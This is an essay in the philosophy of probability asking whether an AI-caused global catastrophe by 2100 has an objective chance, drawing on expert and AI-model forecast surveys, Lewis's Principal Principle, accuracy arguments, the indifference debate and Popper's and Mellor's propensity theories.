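# Objective Chance and AI Catastrophe: Whether a One-Off Event Has a True Probability

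## What "the probability of AI catastrophe" could refer to

An objective chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. Philosophers contrast it with a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The probability that a radium atom decays within the next century looks like an objective chance, while a gambler's 30% probability that a horse will win looks like a credence. Probabilities for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence are much harder to classify, because the catastrophe would be a one-off event with no earlier cases to count.

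Two forecasters could read the same papers, make no arithmetic errors, and still disagree, with one putting the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome won't prove either of them wrong, because both estimates allow for both outcomes. It is therefore unclear what would make either estimate correct. There may be a true probability, such as 7%, that both forecasters have missed, or there may be no such number, in which case each has only described a state of mind.

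### An example with a threshold and a date

Some disagreements about the probability of AI catastrophe arise only because people use the phrase for different events. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes human extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy, and counts all three as humanity failing to survive. It considers a span of a few thousand years and notes that stricter notions of doom have lower probabilities.

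A definite proposition removes most of this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered an event that will serve as the example throughout:

> By the end of 2100, AI causes a global catastrophe that, within a five-year period, kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

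At today's population that means more than 800 million deaths. The word "causes" is still vague. Some panel members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI routes as separate. If the proposition is vague about which catastrophes AI causes, any chance it has will be vague in the same way.

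### How far apart the estimates are

The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. On 10 September the Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question and published the median of their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median probability of AI catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
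| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

A median can hide how much a group disagrees. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date specified. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Wording had a limited effect on the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that three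 of the four variants of the question had a median of 5% and the fourth had a median of 10%.

On 6 November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, and about 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. It would therefore be a mistake to treat their agreement as many separate measurements of one quantity.

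Some forecasters do give probabilities near 50%. More than two years after the 2023 survey, the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of its question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though the audience was self-selected and may not reflect wider opinion. Estimates from named individuals vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. It also warns that many experts give no date and mean different things by doom.

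A Forecasting Research Institute study of March 2024 brought together people "concerned" about AI and "skeptics". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites their probabilities of an AI-induced existential catastrophe by 2100 as 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.001 for the skeptics, a 250-fold difference. The Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, estimates that learning the answer to one of the most informative questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair.

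Some other recent figures are not directly comparable because they concern smaller disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the headline figure from an MIT study of 272 experts, published in June 2026, was a one-in-five chance within five years that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. But the study's definition of a catastrophe, given in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, includes losses above $100 billion even if nobody dies.

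Different definitions explain some of the spread, then, but a good deal survives when everyone answers the same question.

### Credence, frequency and chance

Suppose someone says the probability of AI catastrophe is 5%. On the credence reading, the 5% measures how strongly the speaker believes that the catastrophe will happen. The speaker may be sincere or insincere, and the number may fit their evidence well or badly, but it need not correspond to anything outside their mind. On the frequency reading, the 5% is the proportion of cases in some series in which the outcome occurs. On the chance reading, the 5% describes the world's present situation in this single case, and every forecaster could be wrong about it. Chances can change as events unfold, and once 2100 is over, the chance of AI catastrophe by that date will be 0 or 1.

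Writers on AI risk switch between these readings, mostly without harm. Cappelen and colleagues define P(doom) in one place as the "probability" that AI will destroy humanity and in another as the "chance" that it will. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is more guarded. It says we cannot access any "objective" probability of doom, which leaves open whether one exists.

### What the mathematics settles

All three readings share the same mathematics. In the standard formulation, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, probabilities obey three axioms. No probability is below 0. A proposition certain to be true has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A forecaster who assigns catastrophe a probability of 1% must therefore assign 99% to its absence.

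A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Its definition is

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)},$$

provided $P(B)$ is not zero. The LEAP figures supply an example. Write $C$ for AI catastrophe by 2100 and $R$ for rapid progress by 2030, and pretend that progress can only be rapid or slow. A forecaster takes over the panel's medians, 10% given rapid progress and 2% given slow progress, and thinks rapid progress 25% likely. Then

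$$P(C) = 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.04.$$

If progress does turn out to be rapid, the forecaster should move from 4% to 10%. Bayes' theorem, which follows in one line from the definition, turns a conditional probability around:

$$P(R \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C)} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.04} = 0.625.$$

So someone who learned only that the catastrophe had happened should be 62.5% confident that progress to 2030 had been rapid. This figure makes sense as a credence but is odd as a tendency in the world, because nothing that happens in 2090 can influence the 2020s. Propensity theorists have struggled with this problem.

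The probability axioms don't help to choose between 1% and 50%. If the probability of rapid progress is still 25%, a forecaster who gives catastrophe 0.4% under slow progress and 2.8% under rapid progress arrives at exactly 1%, while one who gives it 45% and 65% arrives at exactly 50%. Both obey every axiom. The shares of a country's land covered by forests and fields obey them too, and nobody thinks those are beliefs or chances. The axioms restrict how probabilities fit together, but they don't determine where the initial probabilities come from or what they measure.

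### Why frequencies do not give an answer

The simplest frequency account defines the probability of an outcome as the proportion of actual cases in which it occurs. This seems to make probability objective, since anyone can count the cases. The definition works tolerably for births and insurance claims but badly for short series. If someone tosses a coin three times and then melts it down, its probability of heads could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 1/2.

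For AI catastrophe, the series has only one member, because the period from now to the end of 2100 happens once. A catastrophe either occurs in that period or doesn't, so its actual frequency is 0 or 1. Both forecasters are therefore wrong whatever happens, as is everyone else who gave a number in between. Richard von Mises, the leading frequentist of the twentieth century, accepted this sort of consequence. He held that it makes no sense to speak of a particular person's probability of dying, only of a rate in a large class of people.

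One can try to enlarge the series by grouping AI catastrophe with other events, but someone must choose which events to include before counting a frequency. Lohn reports that the concerned group in the 2024 study gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics gave weight to the observation that sweeping changes tend to be slow. These precedents suggest different classes with different frequencies, and most of the disagreement between the two groups is about which class to use.

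The other repair is to imagine the repetitions, with history restarting from this morning infinitely many times, and take the proportion of runs that contain the catastrophe. But it is hard to say what should stay the same between runs. If every particle starts exactly where it is now and the laws of nature are deterministic, every run is identical and the proportion is 0 or 1 again. If only the broad features stay the same (the same companies, governments and data centres), the proportion depends on a probability distribution over the fine detail, which somebody has to supply. If the laws themselves contain randomness, the runs will differ, but the proportion then results from chances that were already in the laws.

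Nobody has run the repetitions imagined in each case, so any fact about how they would go must be grounded in something in the actual world, and that is a better candidate for the chance than the frequency is. Even a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever. The law of large numbers makes this infinitely improbable, but that explanation relies on probability, which the frequency was supposed to explain.

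The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who doubts that true probabilities exist outside a few special cases, calls endless repetition "rather unrealistic" in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He prefers to take all the occasions on which a forecaster says 70% and expect the event to happen on 70% of them. This is a sensible test of forecasters but a poor guide to the single case, because two people could give AI catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 50% and have equally excellent records on their other forecasts at those probabilities.

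### Determinism and the covered coin

The imagined reruns depended on whether the laws of nature leave anything open. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with those laws, fixes everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of such a world in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse it all. To this intelligence nothing would be uncertain, and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

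Determinism is a thesis about what the present state of the world fixes, so a deterministic world may still be impossible for its inhabitants to predict, because tiny differences in the starting state can grow into large ones. But if determinism is true, Laplace's intelligence would already give AI catastrophe a probability of 0 or 1. Laplace concluded that probability has to do partly with our ignorance and partly with our knowledge. Theories of chance differ on whether a deterministic world could nevertheless contain chances between 0 and 1.

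Spiegelhalter uses a coin toss to show that one number can express two kinds of uncertainty. He asks someone for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they answer "50–50". He then tosses it, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat the answer. Before the toss, their uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it concerned an outcome still to come. Afterwards it is epistemic, because the coin has landed and they just don't know how. If determinism is true, their uncertainty before the toss may also have been epistemic, since the outcome was already fixed.

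Most real uncertainty mixes the two. Lohn's example is a die of which someone has seen only three faces, so that the roll is random but the markings on the other faces are unknown. He thinks that ignorance dominates in the case of AI risk, and recommends supplementing probability with other measures. The mixture also affects what the second forecaster's 50% can mean. Suppose she believes that controlling advanced AI will turn out to be either easy or close to impossible, and cannot tell which. In the easy case she takes the chance of catastrophe to be 1%, in the hard case 99%, and she divides her confidence equally:

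$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.5.$$

Her credence is 50%, but she is certain that the chance is not 50%. Showing that the two differ would not be a criticism of her, since she would agree.

### Four families of answer

Philosophers have given four main answers to what, if anything, the two forecasters could be right or wrong about. Propensity theorists hold that a situation can have a physical tendency of a definite strength to produce an outcome, even if the situation arises only once. Best-system theorists, following David Lewis, identify chances with the probabilities in whichever set of laws best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit to the whole history of the world. Proponents of dynamical accounts find objective probabilities in processes, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, that turn almost any smooth distribution of starting conditions into nearly the same distribution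 of results. Subjectivists hold that the only probabilities are credences, so there is no true probability that either the 1% or the 50% forecast could be closer to.

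## The Principal Principle: how a known chance should fix belief

Suppose that AI catastrophe has an objective chance of 7%. A forecaster who learned this, and had no special information beyond it, should move her credence to 7%, whether it had been 1% or 50%. The best-known rule for matching belief to a known chance is the Principal Principle, which David Lewis introduced in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis thought it captured everything we know about chance, so it is also a good guide to what it means to claim that AI catastrophe has an objective chance.

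### Lewis's questions about a coin

Lewis starts with a questionnaire about a coin toss planned for noon, and hopes that readers will find the answers obvious.

If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else that matters, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads. Strictly, the 50% chance belongs to the whole setup, which includes the tosser, the air and the landing surface as well as the coin.

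Next, you learn that the coin's centre of mass is off-centre, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that thousands of tosses of duplicate coins gave about 90% heads, but you remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis says your credence in heads should still be 50%. The track record is evidence about the outcome only because it is evidence about the chance, so if you are still certain of the chance, it gives you no reason to change your credence. He calls this sort of uncertainty resilient. Lewis admits that it may well be unreasonable to stay so sure of the 50%, but one can still ask what a person that stubborn should believe about the toss.

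In the third question, it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. Resilience has limits because some evidence, like the witness's report, bears directly on the outcome.

The fourth question, about a coin whose chance you don't know, needs the principle itself.

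### The principle and its symbols

Lewis's rule is

$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x.$$

Here $A$ is any proposition, such as that the coin lands heads. $X$ is the proposition that the chance of $A$ at time $t$ equals the number $x$. $E$ is any further evidence compatible with $X$ and admissible at $t$. $C$ is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences a reasonable person could have before learning anything.

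Nobody has ever been in that initial state. It is a device for separating a person's evidence from how she responds to it, and her actual credences come from conditioning $C$ on everything she has learned. *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle* (Meacham 2010) shows that the device is necessary. Someone who watched the coin land heads has a current credence of 1 in heads, and it stays at 1 on the supposition that the chance at noon was 50%. A rule about current credences that ignored what she had seen would require that same credence to be 0.5.

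Admissible evidence affects credence about an outcome only by affecting credence about the outcome's chance. Lewis compares it to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case once it is settled that the suspect fired the gun. He doesn't define admissibility, but suggests that facts about history up to time $t$ and facts about how chances depend on history are generally admissible. The principle would never apply to anyone who had learned something if no evidence were admissible. But it must exclude some evidence, because otherwise $E$ could be the proposition that the coin lands heads, and the principle would contradict the probability axioms.

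Almost all the evidence people argue about in the case of AI catastrophe is history in Lewis's sense, and so admissible. This includes experiments on existing models, companies' safety records, past treaties and expert surveys. A forecaster who was certain that today's chance is 7% should therefore stay at 7% after reading any safety report, however alarming, that left her certain of that chance. No real forecaster has that certainty, which is why the fourth question matters most.

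### Credence as the average of possible chances

In the last question, you have no inadmissible evidence. You are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%.

To get an answer, write $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ for rival hypotheses that the chance is $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. The probability axioms give

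$$C(A \mid E) = \sum_i C(X_i \mid E)\; C(A \mid X_i \text{ and } E).$$

By the Principal Principle, the last factor in each term is just $x_i$. Therefore

$$C(A \mid E) = \sum_i C(X_i \mid E)\; x_i.$$

Credence should equal the average of the possible chances, each weighted by one's credence that it is the real one. Mathematicians call such an average an expectation, so the rule is that credence should equal expected chance. With Lewis's numbers,

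$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

Now take a forecaster who is 60% confident that the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.02, 30% confident that it is 0.2, and 10% confident that it is 0.9. Her credence should be

$$0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.162.$$

Her credence of 0.162 equals none of the chances she thinks possible, as was true of the earlier forecaster who couldn't tell whether AI would be easy to control. So a reasonable credence isn't a guess at the chance in the ordinary sense. Her best single guess would be 0.02, about one-eighth of her credence. More than half of her credence comes from the hypothesis she thinks least likely.

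The rule also describes how she should learn. Suppose she reads about an experiment, finished last year, whose result she considers 10% likely if the chance of catastrophe is 0.02, 20% likely if it is 0.2, and 40% likely if it is 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the three hypotheses becomes 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and her credence in catastrophe rises to about 0.31. The result changes only how much weight she gives each of the three possible chances, not their values.

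The sum assumes that some chance hypothesis is true, which a forecaster may doubt in the case of AI catastrophe. If she gives half her credence to the view that AI catastrophe has no objective chance, not even a chance of zero, and divides the other half among the chance hypotheses in the same proportions as before, the principle fixes only the second half's contribution, which is 0.081. The rest of her total depends on how strongly she should believe in the catastrophe if it has no objective chance, which the principle doesn't determine. Her total could be anything from 0.081 to 0.581.

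### Chances change with time

Lewis's formula includes a time because chances change, which he illustrates with a labyrinth. You enter at 11:00, toss a coin at every fork, and hope to reach the centre by noon. At the start your chance of success may be 42%. By 11:30 you have strayed into a region from which the centre is hard to reach, and your chance has fallen to 26%. Then your luck improves, and at 11:45 it is 78%. You reach the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance that you reach it by noon is 100%.

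Each number is the chance at a particular time, so a later number doesn't make an earlier one wrong. It is still true that the chance at 11:00 was 42%. The 100% follows from the principle itself, as does Lewis's remark that "what's past is no longer chancy." Once an event has happened, its occurrence is part of history and therefore admissible, so $A$ can take the place of $E$ in the formula. Since $C(A \mid X \text{ and } A)$ is always 1, the chance must be 1 too.

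A later chance is the earlier chance conditioned on everything that happened in between. If the numbers in the earlier illustration with rapid and slow AI progress were chances, the chance of catastrophe would be 4% now and either 10% or 2% in 2030. Neither later figure would show that the 4% had been wrong.

"The chance of AI catastrophe by 2100" is incomplete without a second date, the one on which the catastrophe has that chance. Lewis thinks people who leave this date out usually mean the start of the period in question, which for a forecast is roughly the day the forecaster makes it. Two people who gave different figures in 2023 and 2026 for the same event could both have been right. A treaty that cut the chance in 2035 wouldn't refute a high figure from 2026, because the chance in 2026 already reflected the possibility of such a treaty.

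Information about future chances can be inadmissible. At 11:00, the news that your chance at 11:30 will be 26% reveals that you will have bad luck. Similarly, a forecaster who somehow learned today that the chance of catastrophe will be 10% in 2030 should raise her credence to 10% at once, even though the chance today is 4%.

### The principle as a test of what deserves the name

In 1994 Lewis used the principle to challenge other theories of chance. He argued that philosophers may believe in whatever features of reality they like, but they shouldn't call one of them "chance" without showing that it is something "knowledge of which could constrain rational credence" (quoted in Khawaja 2022, *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*).

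The median answer of an expert panel isn't a chance, even though anyone can look it up, it doesn't depend on what a reader believes, and a sensible reader takes it seriously as evidence. If she learned of a serious flaw in a safety technique that the experts had relied on, she would depart from their median while remaining certain of what it was. Her credence was therefore not resilient, as it would have been if the median were a chance. The frequency with which more intelligent species have driven out less intelligent ones isn't a chance either, because a person can know it exactly and still have good reason to think AI is different.

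Propensities are more contested as a guide to belief, and Khawaja cites Barry Loewer, Antony Eagle and Ned Hall, who all challenged them on this point in 2004. It is logically possible for a coin with a strong propensity to land heads to land tails every time, so it is unclear why knowing the propensity should make anyone expect heads. Theories that build chances out of the pattern of actual events seem to handle this challenge better, because on those theories a fact about chance is partly a fact about what happens. Khawaja doubts that the advantage is as large as it looks. Nobody has seen the whole pattern of events, so a person's estimate of such a chance can also mislead her. And even if a set of laws is simple and informative, that doesn't by itself imply anything about what people ought to believe.

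### Whether the principle can be justified

If the principle is the test, we would like a reason to accept it. Lewis claimed to see only "dimly" why knowledge of his kind of chances should guide belief. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach attempted a full justification, but Michael Strevens objected in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* (1999) that they had tacitly assumed a principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no evidence either way should divide her credence equally. *Probability and Chance* (2005), an encyclopedia article by Strevens, summarises his broader argument that justifying the Principal Principle by reason alone is closely parallel to solving the problem of induction, which is to explain why past experience should be any guide to the future. In both cases, a sceptic can describe a logically possible world in which the recommended policy does badly.

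Richard Pettigrew offered a more mathematical argument in 2012, which *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) sets out. He assumes that credences aim at chances as beliefs aim at truth, so a set of credences is better the closer it is to the real chances. He then proves that if someone's credences break the expected-chance rule, some other set of credences is closer to the chances whichever chance hypothesis is true.

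For example, suppose the forecaster divides her confidence equally between easy control (a 0.01 chance of catastrophe) and hard control (a 0.99 chance), but sets her credence in catastrophe at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Suppose also that distance is the sum of the squared differences across all three credences, and that the real chance function gives probability 1 to the true hypothesis about the chances.

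| | Easy | Hard | Catastrophe | Distance if easy | Distance if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.536 | 1.124 |
| An alternative | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.402 | 0.474 | 1.066 |

The alternative obeys the rule, since $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.99 = 0.402$, and it is closer to the chances in both cases. She doesn't have to adopt this particular alternative, but her own credences have a defect she can detect without knowing which hypothesis is true. Credences that obey the rule never have this defect.

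The obvious weak point is the assumption that credences aim at chances. A sceptic can reply that they aim at the truth, and that a credence of 1 in a catastrophe that does happen is better than a credence equal to its chance. Pettigrew therefore replaced the assumption in 2013. In the newer version, credences aim at the truth, but it is irrational to hold a set of credences if some alternative has higher expected accuracy according to every possible chance function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* concedes that this "does not fully justify the Principal Principle", because it doesn't explain why the chances deserve such deference. The argument does establish what form that deference should take. Deriving Lewis's own version also requires the assumption about chance functions made in the example. That assumption fails for best-system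 chances, which led Lewis and others to a revised New Principle.

Khawaja argues instead from long runs. If someone matches her credences to the chances over many independent trials of the same kind, there is a chance close to 1 that she will end up with true beliefs about the frequencies. Carl Hoefer also appeals to frequencies, but to stable ones in the actual world. One-off events are a problem for Khawaja's long-run argument, because there is no series of independent AI catastrophes whose frequency a forecaster could get right. His second argument, based on accuracy, doesn't need such a series. All of these arguments start from some premise about the authority of chances or frequencies, and I know of none here that would persuade someone who granted them no authority at all.

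### Whether the principle implies indifference

The Principal Principle requires one's credence in an event to be a weighted average of its possible chances, but leaves the weights open. Many philosophers like this limited scope. They accept the principle but reject the principle of indifference, which has a bad reputation because its results can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, argue that this position is unstable because the first principle implies the second.

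Their example has two tests. The chance that the first comes out positive is 0.8, and nothing is known about the second. They make two assumptions about admissibility:

1. Learning that the second test is positive should leave your credence in a positive first test at 0.8, because nothing links the two.
2. Learning only that the tests agree, both positive or both negative, should also leave it at 0.8, because you have no idea how the second test came out.

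Write $f$ for your initial credence that the second test is positive. By the first assumption the tests are independent, so your credence that both are positive is $0.8f$ and your credence that both are negative is $0.2(1-f)$. The second assumption then requires

$$\frac{0.8f}{0.8f + 0.2(1-f)} = 0.8,$$

and the only solution is $f = 0.5$. The same reasoning works for any chance strictly between 0 and 1, and for any logically simple proposition on which you have no evidence. That is a version of the principle of indifference.

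Pettigrew's reply, *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the second assumption. He holds that evidence is admissible for an outcome only if every possible chance function treats the two as independent, and the news that the tests agree doesn't meet this condition. The equation gives some reason to side with him. If you start with $f = 0.1$, learning that the tests agree suggests that both were negative, and your credence in a positive first test should drop from 0.8 to about 0.31. The second assumption is correct only if $f$ is already 0.5, so it seems to presuppose indifference. Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, likewise argue that the result doesn't need anything resembling the Principal Principle.

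In *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021) answer that a starting credence of 0.1 with no evidence behind it is arbitrary, and can't be a reason to call other evidence inadmissible. They also find an awkward consequence in Pettigrew's account. Suppose you know that a coin in Quito has a 50% chance of landing heads tomorrow, and you then read the time of tomorrow's high tide at your local beach. Pettigrew's condition makes the tide time inadmissible, since some possible chance functions link it to the coin. With suitably odd initial credences, you could then believe in heads to degree 0.99 without violating his version of the principle. This is a problem for his account, though a person would need very strange opinions about tides and coins to run into it.

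Even if Hawthorne and colleagues are right, 50% does not become the default credence for AI catastrophe. Their result covers only propositions on which a person has no relevant evidence. They point out that background knowledge about dogs and explosions already makes it very improbable that an unseen dog called Fido is exploding. Forecasters also have plenty of background knowledge about AI, companies and governments. The dispute affects how freely they may weigh it. If Pettigrew is right, one forecaster may reasonably assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to the chance of catastrophe being 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9, while another with the same evidence assigns 10%, 30% and 60%. Their credences in AI catastrophe will be 0.162 and 0.602, and both will satisfy the Principal Principle.

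## Propensity theories: chance as a physical tendency in the single case

The Principal Principle connects chance with belief but leaves open what a chance is. Propensity theorists hold that it is a physical tendency. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it is disposed to break when dropped. Similarly, they think, a coin-tossing device can have a tendency of strength 0.5 to produce heads, even if someone uses it only once. If the present world has such a tendency towards AI catastrophe, then the catastrophe has a true probability that forecasters can get right or wrong, even though it could happen only once.

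### Popper's loaded die

The philosopher of science Karl Popper introduced propensities in articles of 1957 and 1959, after more than twenty years as a frequentist. A puzzle in quantum mechanics led him to the idea, but his argument against the frequency theory can be made with dice alone. He sets out the argument in full in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983).

Suppose someone makes a very long series of throws with a die loaded to land on six a quarter of the time, but uses a fair die for three of the throws. Three throws are too few to affect the overall frequency, so the fair throws belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4. Yet the probability of a six on each of them is plainly 1/6.

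A frequentist will reply that the three throws also belong to a series of throws with fair dice, in which the frequency of sixes is 1/6. Popper says he would once have given this reply himself. But the throws belong to both series, and the frequentist has to explain why only the second one counts. The three throws alone can't supply the explanation, because the frequency of sixes among so few can't be 1/6. The obvious explanation is that these throws used a fair die. So the frequentist adds the condition that a series counts only if the same generating conditions produce every member of it. Popper thinks this small change amounts to giving up the frequency theory, because probability now depends on the conditions that generate a throw, and those conditions exist even if there is only one throw.

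Popper also argues against subjectivists, who may say that the probability is 1/6 only because we know which die is in use. Suppose a gambler knows that three of the throws use a fair die but not which three. She should bet on every throw as if the probability of a six were very close to 1/4, while maintaining that on three of them it is really 1/6. Popper concludes that she can't mean by "probability" a reasonable betting rate given what she knows. A subjectivist can answer that 1/6 is the rate she would adopt if she learned which die was in use. Popper himself relies little on this argument, and the example is a stronger objection to frequentism.

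The propensity belongs to the whole physical situation, not to the die alone. A penny dropped on soft sand can come to rest on its edge, which lowers the probability of both heads and tails. In very weak gravity, a loaded die would behave almost like a fair one. Popper compares propensities with forces, which also depend on the whole situation. He posits propensities to explain observed frequencies, just as physicists posit unobservable forces to explain observed accelerations.

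If Popper is right, forecasters of AI catastrophe can't freely choose whether their precedents are species displaced by more intelligent ones or slow social changes. A precedent bears on the probability only to the extent that the conditions that produced it resemble ours.

### Long-run and single-case propensities

Popper's early work left it unclear what a propensity is a tendency to do. In *Varieties of propensity* (2000), Donald Gillies defends a long-run theory, on which repeatable conditions have a tendency to produce an outcome with a certain frequency over many repetitions. On a single-case theory, a situation has a tendency of a certain strength to produce the outcome on this particular occasion.

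Suárez explains in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* that the main attraction of the long-run theory is that experiments can test it. If a coin is supposed to have a long-run propensity of 0.5 to land heads, and 10,000 tosses produce 6,000 heads, an experimenter should reject the hypothesis. A single-case propensity of 0.5, by contrast, is logically consistent with any sequence of heads and tails. To keep propensities testable, Gillies accepts that probabilities for particular events are only credences. Since nobody can repeat the conditions of this century, a forecaster who follows him can't treat an estimate of 7% as the propensity for AI catastrophe.

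But appealing to the long run creates its own problems. Rosenthal objects in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* that nothing guarantees a propensity will produce the matching frequency. Twenty throws of a fair die have about a 2.6% probability of producing no six. Replying that a longer series will *probably* come close to 1/6 is circular, as it was for frequentists. Infinite series don't help either, because their frequencies depend on the order of the outcomes, as Eagle (2004) points out in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads tends to 1/2, but rearranging the same outcomes into a repeating pattern of two tails and then a head gives 1/3.

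Suárez also asks why the series should matter at all if the generating conditions determine the probability. Suárez writes in *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling* that both Popper and Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who had proposed something like propensities half a century before Popper, moved towards single-case theories later in life.

### What has the tendency?

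A single-case theorist still has to say what has the tendency. One candidate is a repeatable setup, such as a die of a certain make thrown in a certain way onto a hard table. But one event can fall under several setups. Our century is a case of a civilisation building machines more intelligent than itself, and also a case of such a civilisation with several competing companies and nine nuclear-armed states. These setups may have different propensities to end in catastrophe. If they do, catastrophe has a chance relative to each description, but no single chance independent of them.

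James Fetzer avoids this by including every condition that makes a causal difference to the outcome, and no others. For a coin toss, the list includes the speed of the spin but not the colour of the tosser's shirt. Each event then has a single propensity, which it shares with any other event that has the same relevant conditions. For AI catastrophe, the list might run from the inner workings of existing models to the health of particular heads of government. Nobody could write it out, but if Fetzer is right, there is a correct list and therefore a correct probability. The same conditions could in principle occur again, though in practice they won't.

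David Miller and the later Popper go further and assign the propensity to the whole state of the universe at the time, so nobody has to choose a description or judge what is relevant. On this version, the present world has a definite tendency towards AI catastrophe by 2100, which changes as events unfold, like the chances in Lewis's labyrinth. It may be 7% today and 7.1% tomorrow, though if nothing in nature is random, it is always 0 or 1. The forecaster who said 1% and the one who said 50% would both be estimating a real quantity, and one of them would be closer to it.

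No experiment could measure this propensity, because the whole state of the universe never recurs. Popper admitted this in 1990, using the example of our evolutionary ancestors' propensity to give rise to chimpanzees and to us. He saw no reason to deny that such propensities exist, and thought people could still estimate them speculatively.

### Mellor's account of chances and their basis

A tendency of strength 0.5 is an odd disposition. A fragile glass breaks whenever someone drops it hard enough, but a fair coin often fails to land heads even when every condition is right. Hugh Mellor addressed this in 1971 by proposing that the coin displays the entire chance distribution on every toss, 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In his view, the propensity is the underlying disposition that gives rise to this distribution, and the way the coin lands is only evidence of it.

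Radium is his best example. Half the atoms of the commonest isotope decay within about 1,600 years, so the chance that a given atom decays within $t$ years is

$$p_t = 1 - 2^{-t/1600}.$$

The atom's chance of decaying within a century is about 4.2%. An atom that will survive for ten thousand years has the same chance today as one that will decay tonight. Mellor later held that to have such a chance is to have some physical basis, such as a nuclear structure, for a disposition to produce the corresponding frequency of decay among similar atoms.

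Mellor also held that a difference in propensity always goes with a difference in other properties. If a coin is biased towards heads, something else about the situation must be unusual, such as a bend in the coin, unevenly distributed mass or a nearby magnet. By the same reasoning, someone who puts today's chance of AI catastrophe at 50% should be able to point to features of today's world that would make it so high, and explain why a world with a 1% chance would lack them.

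But we need a theory of coin tossing to know that a coin's shape matters and the picture stamped on it doesn't. Eagle, drawing on an earlier criticism by Wesley Salmon, argues that experimenters can confirm such a theory only through frequencies. Nobody has frequencies that would show which features of a civilisation matter. Mellor, like most single-case theorists, also thinks chances between 0 and 1 exist only if the world is indeterministic.

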